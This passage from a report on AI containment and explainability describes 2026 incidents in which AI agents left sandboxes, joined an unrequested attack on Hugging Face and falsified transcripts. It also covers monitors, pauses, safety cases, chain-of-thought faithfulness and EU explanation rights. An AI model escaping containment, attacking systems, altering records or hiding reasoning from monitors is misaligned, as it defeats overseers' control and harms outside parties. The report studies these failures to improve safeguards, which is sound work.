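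Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors. The September escape is better evidence because it was a new event, the alert was live, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

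A monitor also needs records that the agents cannot change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI now recommends storage that prevents anyone from editing a record once it is written.

At OpenAI, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule sensibly requires a reason to continue, but half an hour is a long time for agents, which in July exchanged nearly 300 messages and files in an average half-hour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the command, without relying on each experiment to have its own off switch. Most of the delay now comes from the human decision. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would remove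 that delay but could also interrupt an expensive training run unnecessarily.

The procedure should also require that any restart be approved by someone who has seen both the security team's findings and the researchers' observations. OpenAI's evaluations resumed in July after a repair that fixed the failed service but did not address what the agents had been doing.

After an incident, a team should first tell the people it may have harmed, because they may still be exposed. A full report can follow with the timeline, the missed warnings and the changes made. Writing it takes staff time, and the report may expose the team to claims for damages. An independent investigation adds to this burden. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

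METR had less access than this when it investigated the July attack. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. They also had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and its report is still far more useful than the company's account alone.

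A university group does not need OpenAI's system for most experiments. It could use a computer with no network connection to run the tests described earlier for the form-filling agent. Before each series of tests, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the environment, instead of relying on a partner's assurance that the connection is off. If the group later needs internet access, it can allow only the sites in the test plan and have a person watch the first runs.

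### The scientists' letter and the engineering view

On 13 October 2026 more than 400 scientists published an open letter on containment. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook. dpa-AFX counted 463 names from 34 countries, and InfoCom later counted 499. They made three demands:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems", and should air-gap these models by default at first.
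2. An international body should set standards for alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and for containment that safely allows more outside access. It should also record containment failures.
3. Organisations should have to report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk from AI. On this view, a developer should find and fix the fault, as with any other security failure. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a few days before the letter that the EU AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Her view is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for testing before release, which is when most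 of these incidents happened.

The signatories also blame poor security practice and think safer test environments could have prevented the breaches, according to InfoCom. The two sides disagree about whether good engineering will be enough as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

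The Anthropic incidents support LeCun's view fairly well, since the connection was open and Anthropic calls them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target, and disconnecting the cable would not have corrected that behaviour. The OpenAI incident supports the signatories more strongly, because agents found their own way out of the sandbox and hundreds joined an attack that nobody had requested. Some agents refused to take part, so the model's behaviour mattered as well as the strength of the sandbox.

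On both views, a team planning an experiment now would start by isolating the model and checking that the isolation works. The disagreement matters more when the team wants to relax the isolation. If the problem is only engineering, a well-tested connection to outside systems is enough. If the model's behaviour is also a problem, the team needs evidence about that behaviour as well, and the methods for producing it are much less mature.

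The letter's second demand would take the longest to meet, since governments would have to agree on a body and on who pays for it. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027. This could produce standards sooner, but the body would be judging the companies that founded it.

### Pauses in training

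Several developers stopped work while they repaired their controls. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs of unauthorised internet access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

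The September escape led to a broader halt in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. OpenAI had also paused internal use of a model before the public learned that the company was behind the Hugging Face attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

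These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, which is some evidence that the companies took the problem seriously. But each developer decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to continue. A pause can also be partial. OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to one type of training on one group of models, and smaller experiments continued.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

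### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A checklist only requires developers to show that they ran certain tests, but a safety case also requires them to explain why those tests are enough. Reviewers can challenge any step of the argument.

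Companies usually think about safety before they deploy a product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers also use safety cases for development, including training. The 2026 incidents are a strong argument for doing so.

The main claim might be that training a certain model on a certain cluster will not seriously harm anyone outside. The developer could support it by arguing that the model is unlikely to attempt anything dangerous, that the sandbox would stop most attempts, and that staff would halt the rest in time. Suppose one agent in ten tries to get out, the sandbox stops 99% of these attempts, and monitoring catches 90% of the agents that get through. One agent in 10,000 would then escape unnoticed, so a test with 30,000 agents would produce about three such escapes.

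The real number could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently and that the agents do not help one another. In July, agents shared their discoveries with hundreds of others. An agent that can alter its own records may defeat the monitor and the sandbox at the same time. A reviewer should therefore look for any single failure that would disable several layers.

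OpenAI published its first guidelines for training safety cases on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- **Alignment.** Developers should clean up training tasks so that they do not reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set limits that block a run. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since training might otherwise teach it to hide its plans from monitors.
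- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model from partway through training, and do the same to any service the model could touch.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person on duty and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not other training or the internal use of finished models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers know what each part is for, whereas a new model may have abilities nobody has tested. thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be a very large improvement on current practice.

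By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its own advisory group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These checks go further than a research team approving its own work, but they are not independent.

InfoCom reports that at the start of December, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared standards that would require every company to show it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these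 scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Outsiders also cannot check the scores OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code.

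## Explaining how a system reached its output

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, but a clear and plausible account of an output can still be wrong, and the reader often cannot tell. The Advisory Board wanted AI to explain its calculations but did not say who the explanation was for or how to check it. European law now partly answers these questions.

### What the law asks for

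The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, is the leading case interpreting this phrase.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said that it had weighted certain data about her equally. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive much more, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months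 before and after hers so that she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

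Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would reveal a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

The words "actually applied" matter most for anyone designing a system, because they mean an explanation must be true as well as clear. But the judges did not give CK a test for telling whether an explanation was true, and the first explanation she received pointed to the opposite decision. In practice, a regulator or court will have to check, and it can do so only if the company has kept the model and the data it used.

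Companies may not be able to avoid the GDPR right by having an employee approve each decision based on a credit score. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

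Article 86 of the EU AI Act, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, adds a second right. A person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for recruitment, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

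An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may add little to the GDPR in practice. That is probably right for fully automated decisions. However, Article 86 does not require full automation, so it could help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading an AI ranking.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The July 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the delay may not cover it. An organisation that uses such a system should get legal advice on whether the right already applies.

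Both rights concern real decisions about people. A university group that tests a credit model on old records does not have to explain a refusal, because it has not refused anyone credit, though other parts of the GDPR may apply to the records. A lender that adopts the model will have to explain its refusals, so the group should find out early whether the model's outputs can be explained in a way that would satisfy the court.

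### Matching the explanation to the person

In technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A team therefore has to name the audience before it can claim to meet the definition.

ISO/IEC distinguish *local* explanations, which cover one output, from *global* ones, which describe how the model generally works. They also distinguish *post hoc* explanations, which someone produces by analysing a finished model, from *intrinsic interpretability*, where people can follow the model's own decision process. Publishing a model's millions of weights does not usually make it interpretable in this sense, because nobody can understand the weights by reading them.

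The table applies these terms to a system that assesses loans or medical scans. The first three rows follow examples in TS 6254, and the last extends the same reasoning to auditors.

| Person | What they need to do | Explanation likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix a fault | Global, and about the system's internal workings, such as which types of case it gets wrong and which component causes the errors |
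| Doctor thinking of overruling a diagnosis | Decide how far to trust one output | Local: the findings that led to the diagnosis, and how reliable the system is for similar patients |
| Loan applicant | Understand, challenge or change the decision | Local: facts the applicant recognises and can do something about |
| Auditor | Check for bias or unlawful reasons | Global results across many cases, with evidence that the local explanations are true |

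A loan applicant and a developer may need different explanations of the same output. "Your debts are too high" may be useful to the applicant but will not help anyone find a programming error, and the technical detail a developer needs may be useless to the applicant.

ISO/IEC allow an explanation to express either a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a *justification*, which gives reasons that would be sufficient for the decision whether or not they affected it. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but she also missed a payment last year, which would have been enough for a rejection. "You missed a payment" is then an acceptable justification but a false rationale. Giving this explanation would also hide possible discrimination if postcode is closely correlated with ethnicity.

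ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user may put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to how the system works. It is sensible to leave out technical detail for this purpose, but the explanation should not give reasons other than those behind the output. A company that gave different reasons would fail to describe the procedure it actually applied, which the GDPR requires.

### How feature attribution works

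*Feature attribution*, one of the most common kinds of post hoc explanation, gives each *feature* (an input such as income or a pixel) a share of the credit or blame for an output. Many tools calculate these shares as Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation fairly among the players of a game. The widely used SHAP method treats the features as the players and the model's output as the gain.

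Suppose a model gives an applicant a credit score of 55. The score would be 50 with no information about the applicant, 70 with income alone, and 40 with debt alone. The Shapley calculation adds the features in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

1. Add income first. The score rises from 50 to 70, so income contributes +20. Adding debt then lowers it from 70 to 55, so debt contributes −15.
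2. Add debt first. The score falls from 50 to 40, so debt contributes −10. Adding income then raises it from 40 to 55, so income contributes +15.
3. Average the two contributions of income: (20 + 15) / 2 = +17.5.
4. Average the two contributions of debt: (−15 − 10) / 2 = −12.5.
5. Check the total: 17.5 − 12.5 = 5, which is the difference between the applicant's score of 55 and the starting score of 50.

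If the two effects added up, the score would be 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. The actual score is 55, so this combination of income and debt lowers the score by another 5 points. The method's rule is to split those 5 points equally, so income gets 17.5 instead of 20. A different rule could be just as reasonable.

For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is:

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

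Here *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those features are known. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. In the example, this proportion is one half for each set. The second bracket is how much *i* then adds to the score. Thirty features can form more than a billion sets, so software generally uses shortcuts or samples.

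A model that requires two inputs cannot run with one, so to calculate "the score with income alone", the software typically fills in the missing debt with the debts of people in a reference group and averages the resulting scores. Changing the group changes the explanation, even though the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same. If the analyst compared the applicant with people the lender had accepted, and their average score was 72, the attributions would have to sum to −17 instead of +5.

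### Why attributions mislead

Two simpler methods give different answers from the same four scores. One measures what each feature adds by itself, and the other measures how much the full score drops when that feature is removed.

| Method | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to no information | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| Remove the feature from the full model | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| Shapley value | +17.5 | −12.5 | +5 |

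Income matters twice as much as debt under the first method and just as much as debt under the second. Both calculations are correct because the methods measure different things. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found similar conflicts among popular attribution methods. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work and had no principled way to decide which method to trust. An organisation could exploit this by choosing whichever explanation looks best, so a team should choose its method before seeing the results.

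An applicant is likely to ask how a model's output would change if a feature changed. Choosing Shapley values in advance does not ensure that they answer this question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied whether attributions can answer it, considering methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the attributions sum to the difference between the output and the baseline, as in step 5 above. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both have these properties.

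Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. The average score is 50, and an applicant with an income of €30,000 scores 70. Completeness requires the attribution to be +20, whether the score keeps rising above €30,000 or falls sharply there. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general version. Tossing a coin to decide whether increasing a feature raises or lowers a model's output is right half the time for each kind of model. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no way of interpreting complete and linear attributions can guarantee a better combined result across both kinds. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

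This is a worst-case result, so a method that fails for some possible models may still work for the one a team has built. The result also does not apply to simple linear models, which attribution methods usually describe correctly. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets, and a user normally cannot tell whether a method works for a particular model.

They propose deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. This fits the Court of Justice's suggestion well. Suppose the lender requires a score of 60 and the applicant has €8,000 of debt. The lender could rerun the model with lower debts and find that the score first reaches 60 at €5,500. It could then write: "We used your income and your debts. Your score was 55 and we required 60. With debts of €5,500 you would have qualified." The applicant can check the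 debt figure and knows what to change. A letter saying that debt contributed −12.5 would not give the applicant a target or a reliable direction for change.

These what-if explanations have limits. If the system also uses the ratio of debt to income, lowering the debt while holding everything else fixed may describe a person who could not exist. There may also be dozens of changes that would reverse a decision, and the company chooses which to mention. The company should test several values on either side of the reported figure, because the score may not change smoothly. A change the applicant cannot make, such as being ten years younger, is still worth disclosing because it may be grounds for a complaint.

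Retraining a model can also change the explanation of its output. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examined models whose features are strongly correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio often are. Many credit models use boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If two features carry much the same information, the one used by the first tree is assigned most of their shared importance. Retraining with a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) may lead the first tree to use the other feature.

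Caraker and colleagues prove that when correlated features are interchangeable in this way, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They trained several models on each of 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. They checked the proofs by computer, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a given lender's data. They tested rankings for whole models, so their results do not show what share of individual decisions would have a different explanation.

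Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduces reversals to below 1%, according to Caraker and colleagues, but interchangeable features then have to be reported as tied. The average also describes a group of models, when only one of them may have been used for the decision. A lender that wants to explain the system it applied would also have to base its decisions on the average of all the models.

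### Testing saliency maps

For images, attribution usually takes the form of a *saliency map*, which is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to the model's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a map can contain the same outline of a bird whether or not the model has learned to recognize birds. This matters because most people will find such an outline convincing as an explanation of why a model classified a photograph as containing a bird.

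In the first of two tests, they replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing the model had learned remained. A map that explains the model should change a lot as this happens. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new model to memorise them. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ between this model and a normal one. In their example, the diagnoses of CT scans are randomly reassigned, and an explanation that stays the same cannot be about the link between scan and diagnosis.

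When the network's weights became random, maps from the simplest method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which works from one of the network's later layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

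With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions no longer matched the original. A person would probably have missed the change, so teams should measure the similarity between maps instead of relying on appearance.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the 2018 test depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single object, a trained model and a random one may both respond to the object's edges. The 2021 study therefore used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images. The 2018 result alone is not enough reason to ban the method. A team should run the test on its own task, ideally with images where it knows which part should matter.

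Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced an image classifier, applied the test to its maps, and found little similarity between the originals and those from randomised models. The paper took this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the test can detect maps that do not depend on the model but cannot prove that the remaining maps are correct. A map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

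### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, thinks people should avoid post hoc explanations for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected does not know whether their case is one of those.

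Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read in the first place. Her example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula that American courts used. She argued that for data of this kind, where each column has a clear meaning, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth.

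Rudin's argument is weaker for images, sound and text, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a readable list of rules about pixels would not work. She replies that developers can make part of a network readable, for example by having it compare regions of a picture with typical examples. The classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* similarly adds up separate contributions from small patches of the image, with some loss of accuracy. A user can see that the patch containing a bird's beak counted most, but the network's evaluation of that patch is still hard to follow.

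Another objection is that people may not use a readable model well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, possibly because the extra detail distracted them.

Caraker and colleagues also analysed Lasso, a method that simplifies a formula by dropping features. They found that it concentrates credit even more than boosting does, since it may keep one of two correlated features and drop the other entirely. A lender's formula could depend on income one year and on the debt ratio the next. Each formula would be readable, but an applicant would not learn that an equally accurate one might have accepted her.

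None of these objections justifies using an opaque model for a decision based on a table of a few dozen facts. A team that wants to use one should have to show how much more accurate it is than the best readable model, and why that gain is worth losing a direct explanation. For chatbots and coding agents, no readable model of comparable ability exists.

### The written reasoning of language models

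Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps can leave out things that affected the answer, even though they resemble the account of the calculation that the Advisory Board wanted. Developers generally train these models to reach good answers, and the steps can help with that without being complete.

Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and information that the model was not supposed to have.

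*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes that study's main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of honesty. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly and then stopped helping. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

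Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints, which all pointed to wrong answers, changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. A Claude model acting as judge found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones.

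DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young offers three possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge may have accepted more answers as acknowledgments. The grading method certainly matters. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for key phrases and referred unclear cases to three other AI judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the Claude judge | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
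|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate under one procedure and the highest under the other. A keyword search presumably counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then gives another reason for its answer. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which procedure was more accurate. The percentages therefore help show that a problem exists, but they are much less useful as a pass mark. Some answers would also have changed to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

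Users may see even less than the judges did. In a keyword search, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the final answers. For one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, so a team that needs an audit trail should save the reasoning as well.

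Tests that use hints detect only one kind of omission. Young also describes a test by Lanham and colleagues, who cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on those steps. They found that how much the model depended on its reasoning varied greatly between tasks. A team could run both tests on the questions its own system handles, since a good result on science questions is weak evidence about loan applications.

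In some cases the team can make the reasoning determine the output. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a computer program, then ran the program to get the answer. For a loan application, the model might extract the income and debts from a letter, and ordinary code could then apply the lender's published rule. The code accurately shows the calculation. It does not explain how the model read the letter, but a person can compare the extracted figures with those in the letter.

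Written reasoning can also be useful for monitoring without being a complete explanation. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that the reasoning only needs to be connected to dangerous behaviour closely enough for a monitor to raise an alarm. This weaker property is called *monitorability*, and it can decline from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had decreased. A team that upgrades its model should therefore test its monitor again and check the model's actions separately.

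### Tracing the computation inside

Researchers can also look inside the model instead of asking it to explain its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's study of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model, describes one way to do this. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and the model's response.

1. The researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the original. It has many more units, but only a few are active at a time, and these often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
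2. They run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active unit affects the others and the output.
3. They remove the weak connections and group related units, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of units, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. The researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model output Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph alone, because they changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

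In the same study, a model gave a false account of how it did addition. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from human text and its actual method from practice.

The researchers got a satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in those cases, a graph captures only part of the computation, and a person could take hours to analyse a short prompt. The method is valuable for investigating a puzzling failure, but a company could not use it to explain outputs to thousands of customers.

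### What a project can promise today

How much a team can promise depends more on the type of system than on the explanation software it buys.

| System | What the team can provide | What it should not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of rules or simple formula | The full calculation for each person | That another equally accurate model would agree |
| Complex model using a table of facts | The data used, and tested changes that would reverse the decision | A stable ranking of reasons when features are correlated |
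| Image classifier | Maps that have passed randomisation tests on the team's own task | That the highlighted area is the reason for the output |
| Language model or agent | Saved inputs, reasoning and actions, and results from hint tests | That the written reasoning is the full cause of an answer |

Only the first type reliably meets the Advisory Board's demand as written. The second can probably meet the Court of Justice's demand in many cases, because the company can rerun the model and report what it finds without explaining every calculation.

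It is harder to learn from rerunning a language model. The same application may get different answers on different runs, so a team has to run each version many times. If the model accepts the application in 70 of 100 runs with the original letter and in 72 of 100 when the letter names a different employer, the difference could easily be chance. Even a large difference may be hard to interpret, because changing one sentence can alter the meaning of the rest.

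A lender that lets a language model decide by itself whether to refuse someone credit will therefore struggle to meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The safer design has the model collect the facts, lets the applicant correct them, and leaves the decision to a rule or a simpler model that the lender can explain.

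## Documenting a system so that others can check it

A lender that scores applicants with a short published formula can show each of them exactly how it reached its decision, but the applicants still do not know whose records the lender used to build the formula or how often it is wrong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the reverse case, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Outsiders can check most of the consortium's work, but they have no reliable way to explain why the model gave one person a particular answer.

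An explanation gives the reasons for a system's output, while disclosure is published information about the system, such as its data, tests and limits. In 2017 the Conference toward AI Network Society put the explainability of judgments under transparency and information about technical characteristics under accountability. Usage has since shifted, and in ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), a system is transparent if the people concerned receive relevant information about it. A supplier could meet that definition without explaining any outputs, so customers should ask what a supplier means by "transparent".

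### From datasheets to an international standard

The practice began with two proposals from researchers. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues noted that electronic components come with a sheet describing how they behave, while datasets usually came with no such description. They listed questions for a dataset's makers to answer, including why they created it, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, and what it should not be used for.

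Margaret Mitchell and colleagues did the same for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card gives the model's intended uses, its test data and its results for each group, because an average can hide poor results for one group. If a fracture detector is right for 95% of adults and 60% of children, and one patient in ten is a child, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%.

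ISO and IEC published their standard, ISO/IEC 12792, in November 2025. The ISO/IEC final draft sorts information into four levels:

- **Context:** how the system affects society and the environment.
- **System:** what it is for, where it applies, how well it performs and who can see its internal parts.
- **Model:** its technical characteristics, the data behind it and how often its outputs are correct.
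- **Dataset:** where the data came from, how the makers prepared it, its biases and who maintains it.

The standard supplies common terms, which ISO/IEC intend for any organisation that works with AI. A team can use it to find gaps in its documentation, but a taxonomy does not define how much detail is enough.

### A documentation file

Suppose the university group from the earlier example has finished its form-filling agent. Its file might contain the following entries, which are invented.

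| Entry | What the group writes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 40,000 recordings of volunteers completing 310 public forms, with written consent; 60,000 synthetic examples from a named model; Japanese and English only | See whether people agreed to the use, and which forms the agent has never met |
| Training method | Name, version and licence of the original model; training code, settings and random seeds | Repeat the training and compare the result |
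| Compute | Eight processors of a stated type for 60 hours, with the estimated electricity use | Estimate the cost of repeating the work, and check whether it passes the EU's one-third threshold for a new model |
| Test results | 82% of 600 forms correct, on websites absent from the training data: 90% of the 480 ordinary forms and 50% of the 120 that need attachments | Notice that the agent fails half the time on one kind of form |
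| Limits | The agent sometimes guesses a missing date; a person should check every draft before submission | Decide whether a planned use is reasonable |
| Contacts | One address for faults and another for security problems; the date when maintenance ends | Report a problem to somebody who can fix it |

In the entry on data sources, the group can describe the 100,000 examples it added, but most of what the agent can do comes from the original model, whose developer may have published very little about its data. The group should write "unknown" for the original model's data, because leaving the line out would suggest that the agent was trained only on the examples the group added.

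Developers should also update the file whenever the agent changes and give each version a number. The file is much easier to write during the project than afterwards, when everyone may have forgotten which copy of the data went into which model.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission's account of these duties. Suppliers must provide technical documentation to authorities on request, give companies that build products on the model the information they need, and publish a summary of the training content.

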